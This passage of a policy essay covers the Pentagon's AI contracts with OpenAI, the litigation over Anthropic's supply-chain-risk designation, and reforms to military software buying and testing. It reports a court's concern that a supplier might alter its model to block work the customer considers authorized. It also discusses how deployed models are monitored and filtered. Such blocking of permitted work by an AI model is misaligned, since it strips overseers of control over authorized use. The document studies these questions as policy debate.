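The contract is stricter on surveillance because of an amendment that OpenAI announced on March 2. The original text prohibited only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, and tied that prohibition to existing law. An analyst who bought phone location records from a data broker could have argued that the monitoring had constraints and that the records were no longer private. The amendment prohibits deliberate tracking of Americans, expressly including tracking with commercially acquired personal data. If Amodei is right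 that the law allows such purchases, the Pentagon has agreed to a stricter limit than the law requires.

The surveillance ban still has loopholes. The new language begins "Consistent with applicable laws", which a government lawyer could read as banning only what is already illegal. It covers only intentional surveillance, so it may not reach information about Americans that turns up in a search for someone else. The agreement also excludes the National Security Agency and the Pentagon's other intelligence agencies, which would need a new agreement, perhaps on different terms.

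For weapons, OpenAI relies more on engineering than on contract wording. Its models run only in the cloud, behind safety filters that it controls, and its own security-cleared staff work alongside the users. It says that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself. That is true of a drone that has lost its radio link, but a drone with a working link could receive its targets from a model in a data center. The filters might stop this, but outsiders can't judge because the government redacted the whole "System Oversight" section of the February 27 amendment before The Intercept received it.

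Sarah Shoker, who led OpenAI's geopolitics team for about three years, asked whether the Pentagon had agreed to OpenAI's red lines or OpenAI had agreed to the Pentagon's (Shoker, *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies*). Based on the published text, the Pentagon made some concessions on surveillance and almost none on weapons.

In May 2026 the Pentagon announced classified-network agreements with seven companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. They will provide AI "for lawful operational use", according to Tom's Hardware's *The Pentagon announces AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia*. Joel Thayer had predicted in America First Policy Institute's *In Claude We Trust?* that the government would simply use another AI system, and it found several. These alternatives undercut the Pentagon's fear of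 a corporate veto, and they mean that Anthropic's refusal could not keep the military from using AI in the ways the company objected to.

### The designation in court

Shortly after the deadline passed, Hegseth went further than dropping Anthropic's contract and announced on X that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". He gave his own department six months to stop using Claude and did not make clear which law allowed either measure, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*.

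The formal letters, dated March 3, designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which restricts the use of its products in defense work on security grounds. The letters relied on two laws written to protect federal systems from foreign adversaries, and Quartz (2026) found that the Pentagon had never before applied the label to an American company. Amodei had called the Pentagon's earlier threats contradictory because it had threatened both to label Anthropic a risk and to force its cooperation under the Defense Production Act, which treats a product as essential to national security. The threats are less contradictory than he suggested, because a product the military depends on is also a risk if its supplier might withhold it.

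The Pentagon's conduct is harder to explain, because it was using Claude in the war with Iran while removing it as a security risk, as Kane and Chaudhry noted in War on the Rocks. The Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'* reports that Claude and Palantir's Maven system together suggested hundreds of targets and gave their locations. Changing models mid-campaign might have been more dangerous than waiting, but the Pentagon evidently trusted Claude enough to use it for targeting.

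Two courts have since reached opposite results on the two laws. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled for Anthropic and found that the designation before her was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Her ruling allows the Pentagon to reject Anthropic's terms and buy from someone else, but not to punish the company by ordering other agencies to cut ties or by barring contractors from unrelated business with it, as Popular AI (2026) explains in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*.

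On September 25 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the parallel designation two to one under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block work the department considered authorized under the contract (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

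That reasoning could apply to companies other than Anthropic. OpenAI also controls its safety filters and can update them, and it presents this as a strength of its contract. It differs from Anthropic in having accepted "all lawful purposes," but if OpenAI and the Pentagon ever disagreed about what the contract authorizes, officials could describe OpenAI's filters in much the same terms.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. On November 20, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would take the case, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. Unless a higher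 court intervenes, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defense work, but cannot enforce Hegseth's wider boycott.

### The case for leaving it to Congress

AEI's *When Anthropic and the Pentagon Went to War* accepts that the state, rather than a company's values, should determine lawful military use, but rejects retaliation against a company that declines the terms. This settles how the government should treat a supplier but leaves open what the military may do with AI.

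Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue in *Anthropic and the Pentagon* that if the public finds mass surveillance or autonomous warfare unacceptable, it should get new laws passed against them. Their case looks stronger after the May agreements than it did in March. A contract binds one supplier, the two parties can amend it in private, and the public may have to sue to read it. A statute would apply to all seven companies on the classified networks and to any that joined later. It would also answer the Pentagon's objection, since elected representatives would set the limits.

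The drawback of a statute is that it takes time to pass. In February, Axios' *Congress urged to probe Pentagon-Anthropic clash* (2026) described the Pentagon and the labs as making the rules in real time because Congress had not. A statute also suits surveillance better than weapons. Congress can prohibit agencies from analyzing purchased data on Americans and leave the ban in place for decades. But a law that declared AI too unreliable for autonomous weapons might be out of date within a year or two, so Congress would do better to require independent tests and base any restrictions on the results.

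OpenAI now supports legislation too. In July 2026 it published a set of National Security Principles, prepared with help from David Kris, a national security expert. *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (OpenAI, 2026), which announced the principles, applies them to the company's existing Pentagon work and repeats the three red lines. It also backs legal safeguards for domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and other high-risk uses, on the grounds that companies should help inform such decisions but not make them alone. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to support legislation, because a law would hold its competitors to the same limits.

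Schneier and Sanders also propose stronger legal protections around procurement, so that the government could not force a company to give way on how the military uses its product. OpenAI's July announcement does not mention that idea, though the company told the government in February that it should not designate Anthropic a supply chain risk.

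## How the Pentagon buys software and what the authors would change

The Pentagon wrote most of its buying rules for ships, aircraft and tanks, which take years to design and then change slowly once in service. The largest weapons programs are expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a new capability, according to Executive Gov. Software companies release products early and keep changing them for as long as people use them, so officials never have a finished product to specify, test and accept.

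### One program from request to daily use

If an Army maintenance unit wants a program that predicts which spare parts its trucks will need, someone first has to write a requirement, a formal statement of what the product must do. Shipbuilders need a detailed requirement because moving an engine room halfway through construction is very expensive. But mechanics learn what they want from a program mostly by using it, so a list that officials write years earlier will probably miss useful features. In *The Special Sauce*, Dailey and Rothzeid (2025) advise officials to buy commercial software that meets 80 percent of the need and then improve it with the people who use it.

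The program also needs a place in the budget, where Congress funds the development, purchase and operation of equipment separately. These stages are fairly easy to tell apart for a truck, but a software team may fix a fault, build a new feature and pay for cloud servers in the same week.

The company then has to negotiate a contract, which can take 12 to 18 months under the ordinary rules, by Dailey and Rothzeid's estimate. Most startups can't wait that long for income. Officials often base the price on the hours of labor involved, which is reasonable for a new kind of ship but a poor guide to the value of software that already exists.

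Before software can run on a military network, an official must grant it an authority to operate, which means accepting the security risk. The official reviews the software as it stands that day, but the supplier may want to change it a week later. Patt, a Hudson Institute fellow, urged the House Armed Services Committee to favor continuous authority to operate, under which the official approves how a supplier builds and monitors its software and doesn't have to review every update. He also wanted military organizations to accept each other's approvals.

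Bryon Kroger, a former Air Force intelligence officer, gives an extreme example of the delay. He investigated a failure in targeting software and traced it to requirements that were eight years old. Developers had finished the software a year before the incident, but it had not yet received its authority to operate. Kroger now runs a software company, and his account comes from a paid advertisement in Air & Space Forces Magazine. The Army's latest attempt to shorten the wait is to have AI check suppliers' code in an isolated environment, as Lawrence (2026) reported in *Army to launch Project Gatekeeper*.

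Testers also have to check whether the program works in realistic conditions. Software can change after a test, so the results apply only to the version tested, whereas a ship goes to sea as it was tested.

The Army then decides whether to release the product to units. For a truck, it considers safety, manuals and spare parts. In July 2026 the Army gave these decisions to portfolio acquisition executives, who each oversee a group of related programs (Edwards, 2026, *Army Seeks to Accelerate Capability Delivery With New Materiel Release Policy*). Copying the parts program to every unit takes minutes, but connecting it to each unit's records and training the mechanics takes much longer.

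Updating a truck would send it back through much of this process, and for years the military treated software similarly, but that is changing. The Navy has updated a ship's combat software during a deployment, and the Air Force's vice chief of staff, General John Lamontagne, said in June 2026 that rapid updates were coming to "just about every platform", including old aircraft (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Eyes Faster Software Updates for More Aircraft*).

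### The Software Acquisition Pathway and Hegseth's memo

Under the Software Acquisition Pathway, which the Pentagon introduced around 2020, a team repeats these steps in short cycles. It releases a basic version, learns from users and issues improvements, testing as it goes.

On March 6, 2025, Hegseth made the pathway the preferred route for all software development in weapons and business systems. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Directing Modern Software Acquisition to Maximize Lethality* (2025), also made other transaction agreements and commercial solutions openings the default buying tools for pathway programs that had not yet left the planning phase. In a commercial solutions opening, officials publish a problem and companies pitch solutions in short papers, slides and demonstrations. For example, the Army could announce that it keeps running out of truck parts and see what companies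 offer. Hegseth also barred the services from adding their own restrictive guidance on using these tools.

Albon notes in *In the wake of Hegseth’s software memo, experts eye further change* that the tools had existed for years and that officials and executives greeted the order with "optimism and angst".

Dailey and Rothzeid created the commercial solutions opening at the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office in Silicon Valley. They welcomed the memo but warned that officials who did not know the tools might add so many reviews that buying became slower. They suggested making a contracting officer sign a statement accepting the consequences of a six-month delay, so that waiting would no longer look like the safe choice. They also wanted program offices to find startups through investors, since few startups look for work on the government's contracting website. The Pentagon could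 also offer benefits other than money, such as access to a military test range, which a company building flying cars might value more than a contract.

They credit their method with helping to raise venture investment in defense technology from about $8 billion in 2016 to about $43 billion in 2024. Some of that growth surely had other causes, including the war in Ukraine. Both authors disclose that they now work for firms that gain from such purchases.

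The memo has changed little for large weapons so far. In its 2026 *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment*, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found only three programs on the pathway, up from none a year earlier. Two of them, a GPS receiver program and a Space Force program called FORGE, moved to it after their five-year prototyping efforts expired. The third, the Army's XM30 combat vehicle, uses the pathway only for extra capabilities, while vendors develop its built-in software under other rules. Another 48 programs use modern methods outside the pathway. GAO reviews expensive weapons, so its count misses many smaller software projects, where the memo may have had more effect.

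Staff shortages are part of the problem. Of 48 programs GAO asked, 37 had lost staff. One had lost 38 percent of its core team in a year and replaced a third of those people. Dailey and Rothzeid's method relies on contracting officers with the time and confidence to try something unfamiliar, and the Pentagon has been losing such people.

Hegseth also abolished the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System, the process that set detailed requirements before the military could buy. In August 2026, Army Secretary Dan Driscoll issued a memo giving priority to commercial software and the two buying tools (Bennet, 2026, *US Army to Prioritize CSOs, OTAs In Software Acquisition*). It repeated much of what Hegseth had ordered 17 months earlier, which suggests that the first order was not enough.

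Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects that a major war would remove most of the remaining obstacles, but warns that new doctrine, training and supply chains could then come too late.

### Whether other transaction agreements invite favoritism

These agreements are fast partly because they skip safeguards. The law that requires competition in federal contracting does not cover them, and it is unclear how far a losing company can challenge an award in court. Frank Kendall ran Pentagon acquisition under President Obama and encouraged using these agreements in some cases. In *The rise of the military-technology complex*, published by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in July 2026, he calls them a perfect way to arrange "sweetheart deals." He also worries that a badly written agreement makes it hard to hold a company to its promises.

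The Pentagon made about 1,700 of these awards in 2019 and 7,400 in 2024, when they totaled $18 billion. Its inspector general found in 2021 and 2022 that the Pentagon did not know how many it had, what they were worth or which had moved into production. In September 2025, GAO found that the records were still poor, and the public cannot look up the agreements in the usual spending database.

The Bulletin also points to people who move between the industry and the Pentagon, such as Army Under Secretary Michael Obadal, who came from Anduril. Donald Trump Jr. is a partner at a venture firm that invested in Reflection AI, one of the seven companies with AI agreements for classified networks. These ties create an opportunity for favoritism, but the Bulletin does not show that any official used an other transaction agreement to reward a friend.

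The best reply is that ordinary contracts also favor some companies. A prime contractor can afford specialists in procurement law and a year of negotiation, and a startup usually can't. A commercial solutions opening is still competitive, even though officials don't score every proposal against a fixed list. The National Academies, which have no product to sell, concluded that these agreements can be critical to making military software programs more agile.

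That answers the complaint about competition better than the one about secrecy. The Pentagon could publish the supplier, the price and the reasons for its choice after signing, without delaying anyone. It should be most open about production awards, because a competition for a small trial may decide a very large purchase. Production awards rose from $1.2 billion in fiscal year 2021 to $2.2 billion in 2024.

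### Software companies as primes

Fox and Jain (2023) argue in *Prime Time for Software* that a software company should lead any project whose success depends mainly on software, and hire other companies to supply hardware such as trucks, antennas and batteries. They point out that the Navy usually gives command of an aircraft carrier to a career aviator, because launching aircraft is the carrier's most important job. The lead company would already have a working product that the government could use from the start.

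Their example is the Army's Tactical Intelligence Targeting Access Node, a truck whose main value is its software. Palantir, where Jain was an executive and Fox an adviser, was one of two finalists for prime contractor and won the contract in March 2024, so the Army has accepted the idea at least once.

Fox and Jain expect hardware companies to keep leading the building of submarines and stealth bombers, with a separate contract for the software. The prime contractor for the hardware would still be responsible for most of the development work, including testing. This could let the software team work quickly, but the two companies could also blame each other when the hardware and software did not work together. The government would have to settle such disputes with its remaining staff.

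One of their best cases is the Navy's submarine sonar. In the 1990s the Navy replaced a closed system with a modular one, which it could then upgrade routinely, under budget and ahead of schedule. This is good evidence for systems with replaceable parts, but much weaker evidence for a different reform, putting a software company in charge.

### Who should own the code

The Pentagon worries about vendor lock-in because a supplier it cannot replace can raise prices or neglect its product. Officials often respond by demanding broad rights to the source code, the instructions that programmers write. "Unlimited rights" let the government use, change and disclose the code for any purpose, and even give it to the company's competitors. "Government purpose rights" are narrower, but still let the government share the code with outsiders for government purposes.

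In *The Military's Insistence on Owning Commercial Intellectual Property is Limiting Innovation*, Sankar, Dohrman and Zimmerman (2024) accept that the government should own its data, but object to companies having to surrender core code they paid to develop. Some companies refuse such terms and don't bid. Others make a separate military version that doesn't get the new features their commercial customers continue to receive.

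They also argue that owning code is the wrong way to prevent lock-in, which comes mainly from proprietary interfaces, the connections through which programs exchange data. The Pentagon can require open interfaces and data exports without owning anything else. They would even give the Pentagon broad rights to the connections and models built around their core product. To the objection that the military may need to change software quickly in wartime, they reply that Windows users customize their computers without seeing Microsoft's code, and that the government might not have programmers who could alter a complex product under pressure.

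Ownership matters most when the first contract runs out. If the Army owns the code of its parts program and the supplier doubles the price, the Army can hire another company to maintain the program. Otherwise it has to pay the higher price or start again. MITRE's *Considerations of Doing Business with the DoD* explains that officials fear having to repeat earlier work with a new contractor. Ownership may also save money even if no competitor appears. Hasik (2021), in *The Value of Intellectual Property in Government Procurement Auctions*, set out to test whether a sole supplier keeps its prices down when the government owns the design, to avoid prompting a new competition.

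MITRE warns that the government might pay an enormous sum for ownership rights and still end up relying on the original supplier, because its staff know things that no document contains.

Sankar and colleagues cite the F-35 fighter, but the example supports both sides. The government had the data rights it wanted but still faced a $500 million bill for Lockheed Martin to export the data. They conclude that officials should demand delivery of the data instead of rights to it. The bill also shows how much a supplier can charge once the military depends on it, which is why officials want protection.

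Their essay does not consider what happens if the supplier goes bankrupt, which is a real risk with startups. An open interface helps the Army connect a replacement, but somebody needs the old program's code to keep it running until the replacement is ready.

Buying the code every time would be wasteful. An opinion piece in The Washington Times (2025) opposed "right to repair" proposals in Congress, arguing that the Pentagon would pay for intellectual property it never used. It would be more sensible to agree on a price for the code, and on conditions for releasing it, while several companies are still competing for the first contract. Officials could then buy the code only if the supplier failed or abused its position. They would have most reason to buy it for software like Lattice, which could give its owner the power over licence fees that Panter warned about.

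Even the milder protections are contentious. In 2025 the Air Force issued a memo on software as a service, meaning programs that customers use through the cloud and usually pay for by subscription. The memo required suppliers to let the government take its data "in a usable format" at no extra cost. Sheinbaum (2025), in *The Air Force is Kneecapping Software Innovation*, asks what "usable" means. A company that leaves an accounting service can take its list of transactions, but loses the categories and links that made the list useful. His objection weakens the case for the data exports that Sankar and colleagues recommend, because an export protects the government only if another supplier can use it. The Air Force probably needs a better definition, which it could test by loading its data into a competitor's product before it depends on the first one.

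Sheinbaum was more persuasive about the rest of the memo. It required a separate contract for each service but allowed purchases only from a catalog of approved products, which would not include a new startup's. Only the Air Force's chief information officer could grant an exception. The memo also banned custom code that extended a product beyond its original design, which would have stopped engineers from fixing problems they found while working beside users. Sheinbaum proposed requiring written approval before a company could charge for extra features. After his essay appeared, the chief information officer promised to withdraw and rewrite the memo.

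### Testing after the cuts

Speed also makes testing harder. In *The Pentagon's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma*, Schmidt and Guertin (2025) criticize Hegseth's decision to cut the resources of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation by 80 percent. The office independently judges whether weapons work in realistic combat conditions and reports to the defense secretary and Congress. Both authors used to run it, so they have a reason to defend it but also know what its testers did.

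A drone that works well alone may fail when it has to exchange data with a ship over a jammed network. Only large tests with several services are likely to reveal this, and the companies that make the drone and the ship have little reason to organize them. Schmidt and Guertin also argue that fewer tests could slow new technology down, because commanders hesitate to use equipment whose limits they don't know. They would use automation and AI to run more tests but leave the final judgment to humans. They object that the Pentagon dismissed experienced testers before it had reliable tools to replace them.

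They cite no weapon that failed because of the cut, which was only months old. GAO's later figures cover a different kind of test but suggest a similar weakness. Only four of 19 rapid prototyping and fielding programs had completed, or planned to complete, the recommended cybersecurity assessments before moving to another pathway, compared with three of 12 a year earlier.

Developers can test software frequently without slowing releases. The National Academies found that speed and assurance support each other when developers test early, since mistakes are easiest to fix then. Developers can run many of these checks automatically every time they change the code, but they can't do that with tests of how the software performs in a battle involving ships, aircraft and an enemy.

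### AI models that change after the sale

A new version of an AI model can do better on most tasks but worse on the one a particular unit needs, so someone has to test each version for each use. In September 2026 the Pentagon gave that job largely to the organizations that deploy the systems. These organizations must set risk requirements for each AI capability, check its performance before deployment and monitor it afterwards, according to *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026). Teams that use AI to write or test software must also record which models and versions they used, and treat the resulting code as unverified.

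These rules are useful, and the organization deploying a model usually knows the task best. But it may also be under pressure from a deadline and a general who wants the product. Independent testers should check the organization's work when the AI helps choose targets. Contracts could also require a lab to keep the approved version available until the next one has passed testing. This would protect users from unexpected changes and ease the D.C. Circuit's concern, in the Anthropic case, that a supplier might alter its model to block work it disliked.

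Conditions of use are harder to settle through procurement. Nearly everything in an other transaction agreement is open to negotiation, so a lab can ask for limits and the Pentagon can refuse them. Dailey and Rothzeid thought the Pentagon was often too small a customer to impose one-sided terms on commercial companies. It had more leverage over the frontier labs than that, since several others agreed to lawful-use terms after Anthropic refused them.

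The Pentagon's bargaining power depends on being able to change suppliers. Rebesco and Manganiello (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of a Systems Integrator for Artificial Intelligence*, propose a marketplace where AI models compete constantly. They run Striveworks, a company that sells tools for managing AI models. In the marketplace, software would send each piece of data, such as a satellite image, to the approved model most likely to handle it well. The government would pay for each successful inference, or useful output, and pay nothing for unused models.

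The government could control costs by dividing a fixed sum among the suppliers. If it budgeted $1 million for a month and suppliers delivered 10 million successful inferences, each inference would earn 10 cents, and a company that supplied 6 million would receive $600,000. If the total rose to 20 million inferences, each would earn 5 cents and the government would still pay $1 million.

This suits image recognition, where an enemy can defeat last month's best model with cheap camouflage and a specialist company may have a better one ready. But the government has to know which outputs were successful, and in a war it may find out late, or never, what a target really was. Rebesco and Manganiello also want the matching rules to be public, which could help an enemy as well as a supplier. The company running the marketplace could also become the new source of lock-in.

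The scheme fits a general-purpose model like Claude less well. Staff learn how to phrase requests to a particular model, and engineers build other software around how it behaves. An open interface lets them connect a different model quickly, but they still have to test it on their own tasks, get it through security approval and retrain people. Hegseth's order to phase out Claude set a six-month deadline for this, which doesn't show how long the work takes. Sankar and colleagues suggest using military exercises to see which suppliers can deliver new features fastest. In the same exercises, the Pentagon could take away a unit's model without warning and time how long the unit needs to work properly with another.
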